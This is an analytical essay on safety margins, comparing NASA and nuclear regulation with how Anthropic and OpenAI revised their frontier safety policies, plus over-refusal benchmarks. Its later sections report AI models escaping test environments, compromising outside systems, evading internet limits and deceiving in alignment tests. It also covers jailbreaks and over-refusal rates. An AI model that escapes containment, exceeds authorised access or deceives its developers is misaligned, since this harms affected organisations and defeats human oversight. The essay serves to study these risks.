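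Normalization of deviance differs from finding a limit too strict, because people who discount a limit still know where it is. NASA's engineers had gradually moved the limit, so by 1986 most of them didn't think they were exceeding a limit at all. If an evaluator had asked them whether the safety rules were overcautious, they might have said the rules were fine.

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, argue that repeated success changes what people believe about the odds of future success. Engineers and managers with partly conflicting goals then keep fine-tuning the system, and each adjustment makes success a little less likely, until something breaks. NASA repeated this process with foam that broke off the Shuttle's fuel tank. After years of flights on which foam had done no serious harm, a piece damaged *Columbia*'s wing in 2003, and another seven people died.

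### Drifting toward a boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a more general account of such drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's work as a point moving in a space with three edges. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first edge, its staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and an accident happens beyond the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff save effort to avoid overwork. Both bring the organisation closer to an accident, even though nobody has decided to take more risk.

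Several layers of protection can hide the drift, because a breach in one has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose three teams at an AI developer rely on the same margin of 20 points between an alert at 60 and danger at 80. The training team uses 8 points by training for longer between tests. The testers use 8 by giving the model fewer attempts, and the security team uses another 8 by postponing an upgrade that the evaluators had assumed. Each team believes 12 points remain, but together they have used 24, so the model may become dangerous before the alert goes off.

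Rasmussen suggested that working close to a boundary everyone can see may be safer than demanding an excessive margin, because pressure wears away excessive margins unpredictably. This is a serious argument against very conservative evaluations. But Rasmussen's account isn't quantitative, so developers can't use it to predict how fast a margin will disappear or to decide what size is excessive. The advice also works best for dangers that people can locate. Nobody can show a developer the exact score at which a model becomes dangerous, so some margin is unavoidable.

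### Nuclear margins spent in the open

The owners of American nuclear plants also had to use a safety calculation that was deliberately too pessimistic. It covered an accident in which a pipe breaks, the reactor loses its cooling water, and emergency pumps must keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F. In 1974 nobody knew how hot the tubes would get, so the regulations prescribed cautious assumptions. Analysts had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power, that the fuel gave off 20% more leftover heat than the engineering standard predicted, and that the emergency equipment had suffered the most damaging single failure.

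Later research showed that the tubes would stay much cooler than these calculations predicted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore allowed a second method, which it explained in the Federal Register (1988), the government's official journal. Plant owners could now use realistic calculations if they also estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC accepted a probability of 95%. Owners could also keep using the old method.

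One critic objected that there was nothing wrong with a large margin and that the change was only meant to save money. The NRC replied that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and should shrink as uncertainty does, and that money spent on an unnecessary margin could improve safety more elsewhere. The NRC's first point is convincing, but the second needed figures it didn't have, since it admitted that the safety benefits were hard to quantify.

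Many owners used a formula that researchers had found to overestimate cooling under some conditions. The NRC let them keep it in existing calculations because the other assumptions were pessimistic enough to cover the error. But an owner that revised its calculation so that the predicted temperature fell by 50°F or more could no longer use the formula where it gave unsafe results. Owners therefore couldn't use the margin to raise power while they still needed it to cover the error.

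A second rule, which appeared alongside the NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2000), let owners assume less than 102% power in their accident analyses if they could justify the smaller figure. New ultrasonic meters could measure the flow of water into the steam system, and therefore the reactor's power, more accurately. A reactor licensed for 1,000 megawatts, with an accident analysis that covers 1,020, needs the whole margin if its power reading can be wrong by 2%. If the error is at most 0.6%, the reactor could run at about 1,014 megawatts and stay within the same analysis.

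Before making the change, the NRC searched its records for the original reason for the 2% and couldn't find one. The old rule said that the margin covered uncertainties "such as" instrument error, so its drafters may have had others in mind. The NRC asked the public what these might be. Four power companies, an industry association and a manufacturer of the new meters commented, but the NRC reported no other relevant source of uncertainty from their comments. It concluded that the margin had covered only instrument error. This is weaker evidence than the experiments behind the 1988 change, because a margin can have a good reason that nobody wrote down. But the NRC also argued that a 1% change in power would alter the predicted temperature by about 15°F, while experiments suggested that the prescribed method overestimated that temperature by hundreds of degrees.

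The NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* says better measurement allows increases of less than 2%. Increases of up to about 7% use spare capacity in a plant's design, and Power Magazine reports that the largest reach 20% but require major modifications. According to the NRC's *Power Uprates*, all the increases approved over 20 years added about six gigawatts. Refined accident calculations account for only part of that total. The first increase listed in the NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* is 5.5% at the Calvert Cliffs plant in 1977, long before either rule change.

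Under either rule, an owner who wanted to raise a reactor's output had to apply for a licence change, justify the new analysis and wait for the NRC's approval. The current regulation, eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, still has 102% as the standard assumption, so an owner without better evidence keeps the old margin.

Most of this was recalibration, because the evidence came before the reduction. There may also have been some offsetting, since the NRC conceded that higher power might reduce the overall margin of safety, though "probably only slightly". The accident in question is so rare that years of safe operation can't confirm the NRC's judgement, which depends on the experiments. A public list of approvals also can't show whether any owner used up other margins without asking.

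The owners had as much reason as the Shuttle's managers to want a smaller margin, but they couldn't approve their own requests. They also had better evidence, because researchers had simulated the accident itself, whereas the Shuttle's managers inferred a margin from damage nobody had expected.

### AI laboratories and the missing comparison

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI laboratories are prone to the same drift as NASA. They examine the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In these cases they find pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, warnings that didn't reach the right people, and overseers who had lost their independence. They think AI laboratories now have all of these problems.

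On this account, each model a developer releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one. A developer can also complete every safety process and still drift, as NASA did, because the drift happens through those processes. More tests or sign-offs would then do little good unless someone was prepared to act on an unwelcome result.

All three cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often these conditions lead to one. Suppose 100 organisations work under heavy pressure to produce and three of them have a disaster. A researcher who studies only those three will find pressure every time, but won't see that the other 97 were under the same pressure and had no disaster. Barkett and colleagues say they chose the cases because investigators had documented them so thoroughly, and that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure.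 That is a fair reason, but it doesn't support their broader claim that AI laboratories are predisposed to drift toward failure.

A review of 33 studies found signs of normalization in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If the process is that widespread and disasters are rare, its presence alone is a poor predictor of disaster. A better comparison would include organisations that reduced a margin without an accident, and the nuclear owners would be good candidates.

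The evidence from inside AI companies is thin too. Barkett and colleagues claim that people who argue for caution at AI developers now carry the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. They base this partly on theoretical work, including a 2016 mathematical model and a 2014 book, which can't show how today's companies decide on a release. They also point to safety researchers who resigned in public, but acknowledge that these resignations, like companies' revisions of their safety policies, are equally consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

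They propose a way to tell whether a developer is learning or normalizing deviance. Changes to its safety policy should follow new findings about safety if it is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is normalizing deviance. Changes will sometimes follow both, since a rival's new model can also provide evidence about risk, but a long enough series could still show a pattern.

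Vaughan's idea is also difficult to apply to AI because the industry is young and has no settled standards, so whatever companies already do can become the norm. NASA's engineers had a clear norm to deviate from, since the O-rings were not supposed to burn at all. For AI companies, a written alert threshold at least gives outsiders a fixed point for measuring any drift.

### An AI race with real players

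In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they have a rival. They recruited participants online and paired them to play competing companies, and 340 people completed the experiment. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round.

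Unsafe development also earned more points in every round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. But a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who chose it every time.

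The table shows the average points players would earn under these rules if they made the same choice in every round. The figures are for a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher levels of risk, two players who trust each other do best by staying safe. But if one always plays safe, the other can play a single unsafe round out of nine and win the whole prize by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that player's chance of a setback is only 10%, and their average earnings rise from 59 points to about 99.

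In the main analysis, which left out the first round, participants chose unsafe development 58% of the time. The figure was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People who preferred riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose unsafe development.

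A rival's behaviour seemed to matter more. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. In a second analysis that allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the ratio fell to 1.3, which was not clearly different from no effect. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from differences between pairs.

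The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the study's title implies. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing unsafe development. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When players had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates suggested that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. An analysis that averaged over these situations showed no sign that falling behind increased unsafe choices. The researchers acknowledge that they had not planned these analyses before they saw the data.

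Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how often people would have chosen unsafe development without one. They might have chosen it often anyway, because it paid more in each round. Participants also risked only their own small winnings, whereas an AI company can put other people at risk. The experiment is best read as showing that many people will accept a known risk to win.

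### Competition or disbelief

The participants knew the exact risk of a setback, so they had no reason to think anyone had exaggerated it. Most of their choices were still unsafe. A company may likewise use up a safety margin even though it believes everything the evaluator has told it.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each company spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety as more companies join the race. Companies may keep racing even when they expect advanced AI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them too.

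For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's rivals will cause a catastrophe, in which the company would lose 100. If it stays out of the race, its expected loss is 10. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 12%, but it also gets a one in three chance of a prize worth 15. Its expected loss is then 12 minus 5, or 7, so it joins. It would have preferred that nobody raced and it lost nothing. Better evidence about the danger wouldn't change its decision unless it also changed what its rivals did.

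Competition can therefore explain much, but not all, of what looks like a reaction to an overcautious evaluation. Most drivers in Parker's study exceeded the posted limit even though they weren't racing anyone. Some of NASA's managers treated the warning about the backup ring as a worst case, although the pressure on them came from their launch schedule and the need to secure funding from Congress, not from a rival about to launch first.

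Pressure can also change what people believe. A manager who has to launch on time has a reason to believe the worst case is unlikely, and so does a developer whose rival is about to release a stronger model. Staff at such a company may sincerely say that an evaluation is overcautious when they would have accepted it without that pressure. A survey of their opinions would then show that they consider the evaluation overcautious, but not that pressure led them to think so.

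Seeing what makes a company keep to a limit would be more informative. Strong evidence that the margin is necessary should help if disbelief is the main cause, even if competitors remain unrestricted. If competition is the main cause, that evidence should have little effect, but the company should accept the limit once it also binds its rivals. In the Chicago model, a company that can convincingly commit to slowing down leads its rivals to slow down too, which is a reason to expect this second response. A company that keeps demanding a higher threshold after every competitor has accepted the existing one is more likely to doubt the evaluation.

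## How AI developers have treated their own margins

Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about their frontier safety frameworks since 2023 for outsiders to look for offsetting in real decisions. When a developer changes a safeguard, an auditor can ask four questions:

1. Did the developer say that the safeguard was too strict?
2. Did exposure to risk rise afterwards?
3. Did the developer add other protection?
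4. Does something else explain the change, such as competition, cost or poor measurement?

If a developer called an alert threshold overcautious and raised it, added nothing to compensate, and was under no special pressure, that would be offsetting caused by perceived conservatism. If the developer already had good evidence for the change, it would be recalibration.

The answers depend on what companies choose to publish. A team that thinks an alert is silly and responds by giving the model fewer attempts at the test is unlikely to announce it, so an audit of public documents will probably miss some offsetting. The audit may also find offsetting where there was none, because a company that dropped a precaution it couldn't afford may prefer to say it no longer thinks the precaution is necessary.

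### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, stated its safety margin in units of effective compute. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), explains that this measure combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. A model's effective compute rises fourfold if the model improves at the relevant tasks as much as it would have with four times the training computation, even if the improvement came from a better method on the same chips.

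The 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It also called for a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would trigger while a model was still well short of the dangerous level.

Suppose a model has 100 units of effective compute and the tests don't trigger. With a sixfold buffer, danger should begin no lower than 600. The next test is due by 400, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for improvements that effective compute doesn't capture. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic informally estimated that such improvements had been worth about a factor of three a year. At that rate, three months of improvements are worth a factor of 1.3, which is within the remaining 1.5, but six months are worth 1.7, which exceeds it.

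In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic (2026) also disclosed on its policy updates page that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because it couldn't measure with confidence how far a model was from the threshold.

Anthropic's stated reasons, in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), were that the science of evaluation was too immature to justify a precise buffer and that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve their methods. The latest round had finished three days late. Anthropic did write that fixed tests could be "overly conservative relative to the actual threshold of concern", but added that they could also miss new risks. It made these points to explain why it now required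 a written case that a model is far from each threshold, and it didn't say that the buffer was too large.

The longer interval may even have made testing more effective. Two rushed tests that each catch a danger half the time would together catch it 75% of the time, if their errors were independent. One careful test that catches it 90% of the time would do better, although it might come three months later. Exposure could still have risen, because a model could now improve for twice as long before someone tested it thoroughly.

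In October 2024, Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. This is more worrying for anyone who relies on a test score, because leaving out these techniques lowers the score, just as weaker tools produced the score of 58 in the earlier example. Anthropic thought the tests were unlikely to have missed much, and it began to track such gaps. It gave no sign that staff had skipped the techniques because they found the tests overcautious, but skipping them shrinks the margin whatever the reason.

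### An autonomy threshold that Anthropic thought too strict

In the same revision, Anthropic weakened a safeguard that it had come to think was unnecessary. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would have needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protection, a set of safeguards against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. After October 2024, such a model would only prompt Anthropic to run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster. Anthropic explained that it had picked the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that it now believed those abilities "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard" at the levels it had first considered.

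Anthropic stated plainly in the changelog that the safeguard was too strict, without mentioning competitors. But it did not include the evidence behind this conclusion, so an auditor can't easily tell whether the change was recalibration or offsetting.

The loss of protection was probably small. Anthropic added a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research. According to its 2025 policy, it also aimed to meet the ASL-3 security standard, or come close, by the time a model reached the autonomy checkpoint. Although this was only an aim, Anthropic started using ASL-3 safeguards for some models in May 2025, seven months after the change.

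There was also a dispute about how Anthropic had tested for autonomy. The 2023 policy named five placeholder tasks, and Anthropic replaced them without first amending the policy, as one reading of it required. Anthropic replied that the policy was ambiguous and that the new tests better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. That may be true, and five tasks are a weak basis for any threshold. But a fixed list prevents a developer from swapping the tasks once a model starts to pass them. An auditor would need the same model's results on both sets to find out whether the switch made the threshold harder to reach.

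### Two decisions in May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Earlier versions had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the company had to guard against. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Sophisticated insiders are people inside the company who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

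Anthropic argued that the threats in question did not warrant protection against the few employees who could steal the model's weights. In its analysis, the danger from biological weapons comes from large numbers of users getting hold of an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft by one of these employees. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model.

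The timing suggests that cost may have played a part. Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it, since it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use that same month. Controls on trusted researchers are expensive and slow their work. Anthropic may have sincerely thought the wider standard excessive and also been unable to meet it in time. Protection was lower than under the earlier plan but higher than the month before, when Anthropic's models had only ASL-2 safeguards.

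Anthropic's decision to use ASL-3 safeguards is evidence against offsetting. Anthropic had not established that any model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but its policy required it to act as if a model had crossed a threshold whenever it couldn't show that the model was far enough below it. Such a rule is bound to produce false alarms, and a company that resented it could have argued that its tests were inconclusive and carried on without the safeguards. Anthropic applied them as a precaution, and later wrote that the burden on its operations had been reasonable.

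### The February 2026 rewrite

That experience led Anthropic to doubt that thresholds could work as it had hoped. Announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

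The new version dropped what many people had read as a promise to pause if Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It also moved the strictest security measures from Anthropic's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that some of the strictest measures might be impossible for one company to carry out alone.

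Anthropic did not say that the old safeguards were stricter than the danger required, and it still recommends very strong ones, provided that everyone adopts them. Its explanation fits competitive pressure much better than disbelief that the safeguards were needed. As suggested earlier, a company held back by competition should accept a limit once it also binds its rivals. Anthropic's policy is consistent with this. In an appendix, the company commits to delaying development if necessary to match its competitors' safety, once it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. That situation hasn't arisen, so this is still only a promise.

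Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, assessed the rewrite for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They found that Anthropic had weakened its commitment to stronger protection later but had not lowered any protection already in place. They worried that without the pledge to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the pledge had always had an exception. In 2023 the exception applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it applied whenever any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On balance, Williams and Freund preferred honesty about the constraints to a pledge that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

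Others judged the change more harshly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Williams and Freund also report that, under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have led to very costly safeguards or a pause. Redwood Research predicted a similar problem for companies under strict legal limits. When crossing a conservative threshold has severe consequences, developers can therefore lose part of the margin when measuring whether a model has crossed it, even if nobody asks to change the threshold.

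Anthropic's removal of one threshold deserves more suspicion than the rest of the rewrite. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that its models might pursue goals of their own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

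In terms of the earlier example, the developer removed the alert at 60 when its model was scoring close to 60. Anthropic did add other protections. It had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for its strongest models, and the new policy requires a broader risk report every three to six months. It also set public safety goals and, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), finished one of them, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, about three months early. But reporting on a risk does not limit it. Two plausible reasons for the change are that it was hard to measure where the threshold lay and that having to act on it would have been burdensome.

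Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, most recently on July 8, 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as the newest on December 2. That version narrowed the remaining threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI has automated research. The July change mainly concerned the second condition. By Anthropic's definition, if progress normally amounts to a ninefold increase in effective compute a year, doubling it means an 81-fold increase, or two years' progress in one. If progress without AI help had slowed to threefold a year and AI tools brought it back to ninefold, the tools would have doubled the rate, but Anthropic would not count that as meeting the condition, because the overall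 pace would be no faster than before.

Anthropic says it wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration and has found this hard to put into words. Its reasoning is sound if the other causes of slower progress continue. If they ended, the full effect of the tools would appear all at once, and a stricter threshold would have given earlier warning.

### OpenAI's test with reduced safeguards

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI can use this clause to lower its own margin without claiming that the margin is too large. It did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra, the model that tested the framework most severely in 2026.

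In July 2026, before those announcements, some of OpenAI's other models got out of an isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had "reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks".

Testers have good reason to reduce a model's safeguards. A model that refuses to attack anything will score low on a test of attacking ability, and that score could understate the danger. But with the safeguards reduced, the test relies heavily on isolating the model. A conservative evaluation can therefore create a risk even if nobody considers it overcautious.

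The isolation may have made the testers feel safe and take less care over other safeguards, which would be risk compensation. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had not been monitoring all the training and test runs in which models used tools. But it had concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous, so limited resources explain the gap at least as well as misplaced confidence does. OpenAI has not said that anyone thought the missing safeguards were excessive.

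### Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of danger. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

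OpenAI slowed Astra over a critical cyber risk after only preliminary tests, though it could have waited for firmer evidence. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak, who was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". People who resented a conservative evaluation would be unlikely to take pride in that caution.

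On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed further restrictions. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

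OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, after further tests had shown that Astra could find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. The precaution of August 7 was therefore not a false alarm, and OpenAI's staff learned this after only 25 days. Most conservative evaluations never get such clear confirmation, so Astra may be a poor guide to how a company reacts after several disruptive false alarms.

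The framework was not the only cause of OpenAI's restraint. The Hugging Face incident had also shown staff and the public what could go wrong. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident specifically, but it later wrote that it had paused training after the incident to make its systems more secure. A shortage of computing power can't explain the August pause, although pausing training does free some up. The shortage came later, from heavy use of Astra after its release. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to an expensive plan in September to save capacity.

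The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for these assessments in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report were right, OpenAI would have cut one kind of protection shortly before adding others.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and released Astra in early September, at first limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Release increased exposure, but OpenAI had also strengthened the safeguards. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that were not refused therefore fell by a factor of almost five, from 41% to 8.5%. If each successful request could do more than five times as much harm with Astra, the better refusals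 alone would not offset the added harm. OpenAI has further layers of protection, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, so this is not an estimate of the total risk.

OpenAI released Astra with some safeguards that it expected to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that these safeguards might interrupt even work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would adjust them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. That would be recalibration if OpenAI relied on evidence about which alarms were false, but offsetting if it was only yielding to complaints.

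### Pauses, a shelved model and a delay

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on the strength of its new safety requirements. Twenty-three days later, on September 20, an internal research model got around the limits on its internet access. Monitoring caught the problem within minutes, but as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports, an automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time until October 1. A developer that goes further because it feels protected depends on that protection working, and OpenAI's controls still had gaps.

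On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said Astra fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal*, which first reported the story, described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

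This is strong evidence against the idea that developers routinely use up a margin they find inconvenient. OpenAI accepted the result of its own test even though it had a finished model, a release date and competitors. It did have other reasons to be careful, including a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI may also have lost little, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 28, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models.

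Anthropic's attitude changed over the same months. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, TechSpot had reported that Anthropic's agents had also escaped a test environment and broken into three organisations' systems.

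On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

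The delay slows development, but perhaps not by much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In his essay, Amodei also proposes principles for AI legislation and presents Anthropic's actions as voluntary steps towards them, so the company may have wanted to persuade lawmakers as well as to reduce risk. Still, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic held back. Changes to a written policy are therefore an unreliable guide to how much risk a company will take.

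### How many cases show offsetting

The table applies the audit to eight occasions on which Anthropic or OpenAI weakened a safeguard or permitted itself to do so. It leaves out the five autonomy tasks and OpenAI's preparedness team because it isn't clear that either case reduced protection.

| Change | Did the developer call the safeguard too strict? | Other protection | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
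| Anthropic drops the sixfold buffer, 2024 | No | Written case that a model is far from each threshold | Poor measurement |
| Anthropic doubles the test interval, 2024 | No | More thorough tests | Cost in staff time |
| Anthropic turns the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint, 2024 | Yes | More tests and a new threshold for AI research | Perceived conservatism, possibly justified |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders, 2025 | Yes | First use of ASL-3 safeguards | Perceived conservatism or cost |
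| OpenAI allows itself to respond to a rival's release, 2025 | No | None needed unless OpenAI uses the clause | Competition |
| Anthropic rewrites its policy, February 2026 | No | Risk reports and public safety goals | Competition, with cost and poor measurement |
| Anthropic narrows the AI research threshold, July 2026 | Only for one scenario | None specific to this change | Difficulty of defining what to measure |
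| OpenAI tests models with reduced safeguards, 2026 | No | Isolation, which failed | Need to measure full ability |

None of the eight cases clearly shows a developer using up its safety margin because it saw an evaluation as overcautious. Two might, the autonomy threshold and the exclusion of insiders, but recalibration could explain the first and cost the second. Competition best explains two of the other six, cost explains one, and measurement problems explain three. A stricter reader might also count the July 2026 change as a possible example, since Anthropic decided that one kind of acceleration didn't call for the full safeguards.

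On five occasions the same companies added protection or gave up speed: Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025, OpenAI's two pauses, the shelved model and Anthropic's delay. The most relevant are Anthropic's safeguards and the first restrictions on Astra, because in both cases the developer could not rule out a danger and acted as though it were real. Companies have good reason to publicise such decisions and little reason to publicise the opposite, so we cannot tell how often each happens by comparing these five cases with the eight opposite ones.

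The count also covers mostly formal decisions, which leave a public record. A team that doubts an evaluation can use up the margin more easily by changing how it runs the test than by making a formal decision. The clearest published example of weaker testing is still Anthropic's admission in 2024 that some of its tests lacked basic techniques. Auditors could look for a link between doubts and weaker testing by asking staff whether they think a test is overcautious and checking whether those who do give models fewer attempts and weaker tools.

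## How deployers and users treat safeguards they find excessive

AI products record what people do when a safeguard interrupts their work, whereas a development team that quietly weakens a test leaves little evidence. Many of the people interrupted are deployers, such as programmers who let an AI agent (a model that takes actions like running commands) work on their code. The model may refuse a request, a separate filter may block it, or the agent may ask for permission before acting.

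In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a probe checks the model's internal activity and flags conversations that seem to concern cyberattacks. A second model then decides whether to block the flagged conversations. When one is blocked, on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the user gets a weaker answer.

### Counting false alarms

Researchers count false alarms by asking models harmless questions that sound dangerous. XSTest, published by Röttger and colleagues in 2024, was an early standard. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes XSTest as 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and says it may be getting too easy for the best models. Researchers need the unsafe prompts because a model that answered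 everything would never raise a false alarm.

*OR-Bench* (2024) extended the method to 80,000 prompts and 32 models. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) added longer conversations and counted partial refusals separately from full ones.

Developers now publish such rates themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives results for harmless and harmful requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Anthropic tested each model with and without the standing instructions it receives on claude.ai, the company's chat service.

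| Model | Harmless requests refused: model alone | Harmless requests refused: claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely: model alone | Harmful requests handled safely: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

With every model, the instructions made answers to harmful requests safer but also caused more mistaken refusals of harmless ones. For Fable 5.1, unsafe answers fell from about 53 to 5 per 1,000 harmful requests, while mistaken refusals rose from none to about 3 per 1,000 harmless requests.

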